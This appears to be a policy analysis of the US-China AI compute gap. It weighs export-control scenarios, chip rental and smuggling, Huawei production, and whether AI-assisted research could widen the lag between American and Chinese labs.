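Rhodium's two figures for 2030 depend on whether Chinese chip production grows slowly or quickly. Epoch AI's forecast is closer to the slow case. IFP assumed that China would make only 167,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, so its ratio of 31 is already out of date. With Epoch AI's newer figures for Nvidia and Huawei, the same calculation gives about 20.

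### If foreign rental closes

Chinese developers rent only about a third of their compute abroad, but they seem to use that share for some of their most important training runs. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned US chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on US chips in Southeast Asia. A company that lost access to these chips would have to move its flagship training to chips in China that are already in use.

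Suppose a developer uses 10% of its compute for final training runs, 40% to serve users and 50% for experiments and generating data. If it loses a third of its compute and cuts everything equally, its next model will have about 18% fewer active parameters and train on 18% fewer tokens. If it instead keeps the same compute for final runs and users, its compute for experiments and data will fall by two-thirds, from 50% of the original total to 17%. Most developers would probably protect their flagship model and paying customers, so the damage would show up later because they would have discovered fewer new methods.

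A compute shortage would limit data generation less than experiments, because data generation doesn't need one large cluster. Labs could use Huawei's chips with slower memory to read and filter source documents. Other companies could also keep serving open models abroad on US chips.

MiniMax says it already faces this kind of shortage. Chi and Xu (2026) reported in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited compute as the biggest constraint. Yan also said that a redesign had made M4's overall efficiency 55 times what it was two months earlier. A gain that large can't apply to training in general, because MiniMax would then hardly be short of compute, but it could free many chips from serving users.

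Stopping smuggling would take longer to have an effect because the chips already in China would keep working, but they would meet a smaller share of a developer's compute needs each year as models and competitors' clusters grew. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that US companies are also clamping down on distillation, so Chinese developers may lose two substitutes, smuggled chips and distillation, at once.

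### If the present rules continue

The present rules already restrict foreign rental, so their effect on the ratio depends on how many licences the US government grants. Rhodium's transactional path, in which Chinese firms rent through large US cloud companies, is closest to a generous policy. Rhodium expects a muddled path between generosity and strict enforcement.

Chinese developers would gain a lot of compute even if the ratio between them and US labs stayed the same. If ByteDance matched OpenAI's recent growth of 2.4-fold a year, it would have about 2 million B300 equivalents at the end of 2028, more than OpenAI has now. It could train a model with 2.4 times as many active parameters on 2.4 times as many tokens. Making a 200-trillion-token dataset of the kind described earlier and training on it would take a month on a tenth of ByteDance's compute, compared with six months today. DeepSeek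 would still need about 11 months. Both could run nearly six times as many experiments of today's size, but US labs' compute would have grown by the same factor.

Chinese companies can't keep this pace with Chinese chips alone. The five developers with the most compute would need another 3.1 million B300 equivalents in two years. At a million H100 equivalents a year, Huawei would make fewer than 900,000 B300 equivalents in that time, and many other companies want them. Developers would have to import or rent most of the rest. Legal imports look unlikely to supply enough, since Nvidia's latest quarterly outlook assumed no revenue from data centre chips in China (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). Keeping the ratio constant would therefore require a lot of licensed rental or smuggling.

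### If the US sells advanced chips freely

McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in a year. These chips would provide as much compute as more than 1.2 million B300s, about twice what the top five Chinese developers have. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, ByteDance's compute would nearly double.

If the developer in the earlier example doubled its compute without serving more users, it would have 2.7 times as much for training, experiments and data. This would matter more than the 1.4-fold increase in both model size and training tokens that a doubled training budget allows. If the US also sold Blackwell racks to China, developers there could train and serve very large models more efficiently. Chinese cloud companies might then use the extra chips to compete abroad, which would leave fewer for research.

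For IFP's fourfold ratio to hold, Chinese companies would have to buy about 1.1 million B300 equivalents in 2026. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 per B300, the chips alone would cost $44 billion. ByteDance's capital budget for the year and Alibaba's average annual AI budget total about $41 billion. These budgets would presumably rise if the US sold more chips, but smaller developers would still be short of money.

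Beijing could also refuse the chips to make China more self-reliant, although McGuire thinks its refusal of the H20 was a negotiating tactic. Nvidia can already sell the H200 to China under licence, but its outlook suggests that US permission isn't enough to ensure sales.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a different case for selling, arguing that tighter controls push China to make its own chips faster, while sales would keep it dependent on US technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but the argument has some support. Epoch AI expects that if more Chinese developers worked on Ascend chips, they would find faults in Huawei's software and help improve it. Shares in Chinese chip suppliers rose after the November rule, as Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports.

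IFP replies that Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity, not customers. Epoch AI's memory estimates support this through 2028. Better software could make each Ascend chip more useful, but it wouldn't provide the missing HBM. The effect Huang describes could matter more by 2030, when Rhodium's ratio under strict controls is 17 if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 if it grows quickly.

### Whether AI researchers would widen the lag

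The lag might grow even if the compute ratio stays constant, if AI systems take over more of the research. A lab with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies of a model to write code, design experiments and interpret the results. If those copies find better methods, the lab's next model will be better at research. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" in this way.

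METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup.

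The effect on the lag depends on whether Chinese labs speed up too. Let u be the US labs' speed and f the Chinese labs' speed, both as multiples of their earlier common pace. If the lag starts at L₀ and the speeds change at time zero, the lag at a later time t is

L = t − (f × t − L₀) / u

once Chinese models have passed the level US labs had reached at time zero. Starting from a seven-month lag at the end of 2026, with US labs twice as fast as before, the formula gives these results:

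| Chinese labs' speed | Lag at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.5 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 9.5 months |
| Twice as fast | 3.5 months |

The lag halves in the last row because both sides make the same progress in half the time. In the first row, the lag wouldn't change for seven months, because Chinese models would still be reaching levels that US labs had passed before they sped up. A steady lag today is therefore weak evidence against the feedback argument.

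METR's finding is also limited evidence for it. Well-specified tasks are the easiest for AI to practise and for evaluators to score, and progress may be slower on research without a clear measure of success. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers. A speed-up at one company doesn't show that labs with less compute gain less from AI.

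Chinese labs are likely to run short of compute for experiments before they run short of compute for AI agents that do research. On the earlier assumptions, one B300 can generate about 2,250 tokens per second with a model that has 100 billion active parameters, enough for 45 agents at 50 tokens per second each. A tenth of DeepSeek's chips could run more than 150,000 such agents. Long histories would reduce that number a lot, but even 15,000 agents could propose far more experiments than DeepSeek has the chips to run.

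That bottleneck could help either side. US labs can test more of their agents' ideas, so they should find more good ones. But returns may diminish as they work through the best ideas, and Chinese labs can copy methods that become public. Chinese developers can also use US models as research assistants, which Anthropic says they already do. Rhodium considers it unresolved whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. Nobody has built such a system, so the first row of the table is meant as a possibility to plan for rather than a forecast.

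### Whether compute decides who leads

Anthropic, Pilz and Khan, and Epoch AI all think that compute strongly influences who leads. Epoch AI calls it the biggest factor but accepts that imitation and efficiency can partly make up for a shortage. Anthropic goes further, saying that talent, data and better algorithms are "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Anthropic thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightens controls and stops distillation.

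The lower end of that range is realistic. If Chinese developers have no substitutes for compute, a compute ratio of 12 to 17 implies a lag of about 11 to 13 months at the earlier growth rates of 4.5 times a year for compute and 3 times a year for methods. A lag of 24 months would need a ratio of about 180, or 36 at the slower rates of 2.4 and 2.5. No published estimate is close to 180, so the upper end depends on slow progress or on the feedback argument. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from weaker rivals. According to Rhodium, Anthropic also argues that the US can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too.

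Lennart Heim thinks compute matters more for the whole economy than for any one model. In a RAND commentary from spring 2025, he compares AI systems to virtual employees. A country with ten times the compute can put about ten times as many of them to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research, even if the two countries' models are equally good. Heim also predicted that China would probably match US models in 2025, but it did not. The mistake weakens his forecast about models but not his argument about the economy, because running more copies of a model always takes more compute.

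Gul expects China's large number of competitive developers to matter more than any one developer's compute. China doesn't depend on any one of them, and different companies may beat US labs at different things. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within a year had almost a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Brookings similarly describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

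However, marketplace traffic partly reflects low prices and doesn't show that Chinese companies can build the strongest general model. Breadth also divides scarce chips among many companies. If AI takes over much of AI research, one lab with the best research model could gain more than ten labs that each lead in a specialised field. But for a factory or office that needs a cheap model for routine work, what Gul and Brookings measure may matter more than a few months' lead at the frontier.

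Several Chinese AI leaders are closer to Epoch AI's view. Speakers at a Beijing conference in January 2026 put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One called even that "highly optimistic". Lin Junyang said daily demand already took up most of Alibaba's compute, while US labs were putting huge amounts into next-generation research. Zhipu's Tang Jie thought the gap might be widening because US companies had many unreleased models.

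These forecasts came before Kimi K3 and the November export rule, and the speakers had an interest in drawing attention to their shortage of chips. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic at the same event, saying that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. Yao thought this would require China to make better chips, get more businesses to use AI and put more resources into basic research. Yao also said Chinese teams were very good at getting the most out of a few chips but lacked the "risk-taking spirit" to define the next approach to AI. With more compute, a failed experiment would use up a smaller share of a team's resources, though that alone wouldn't make the team more willing to take risks.
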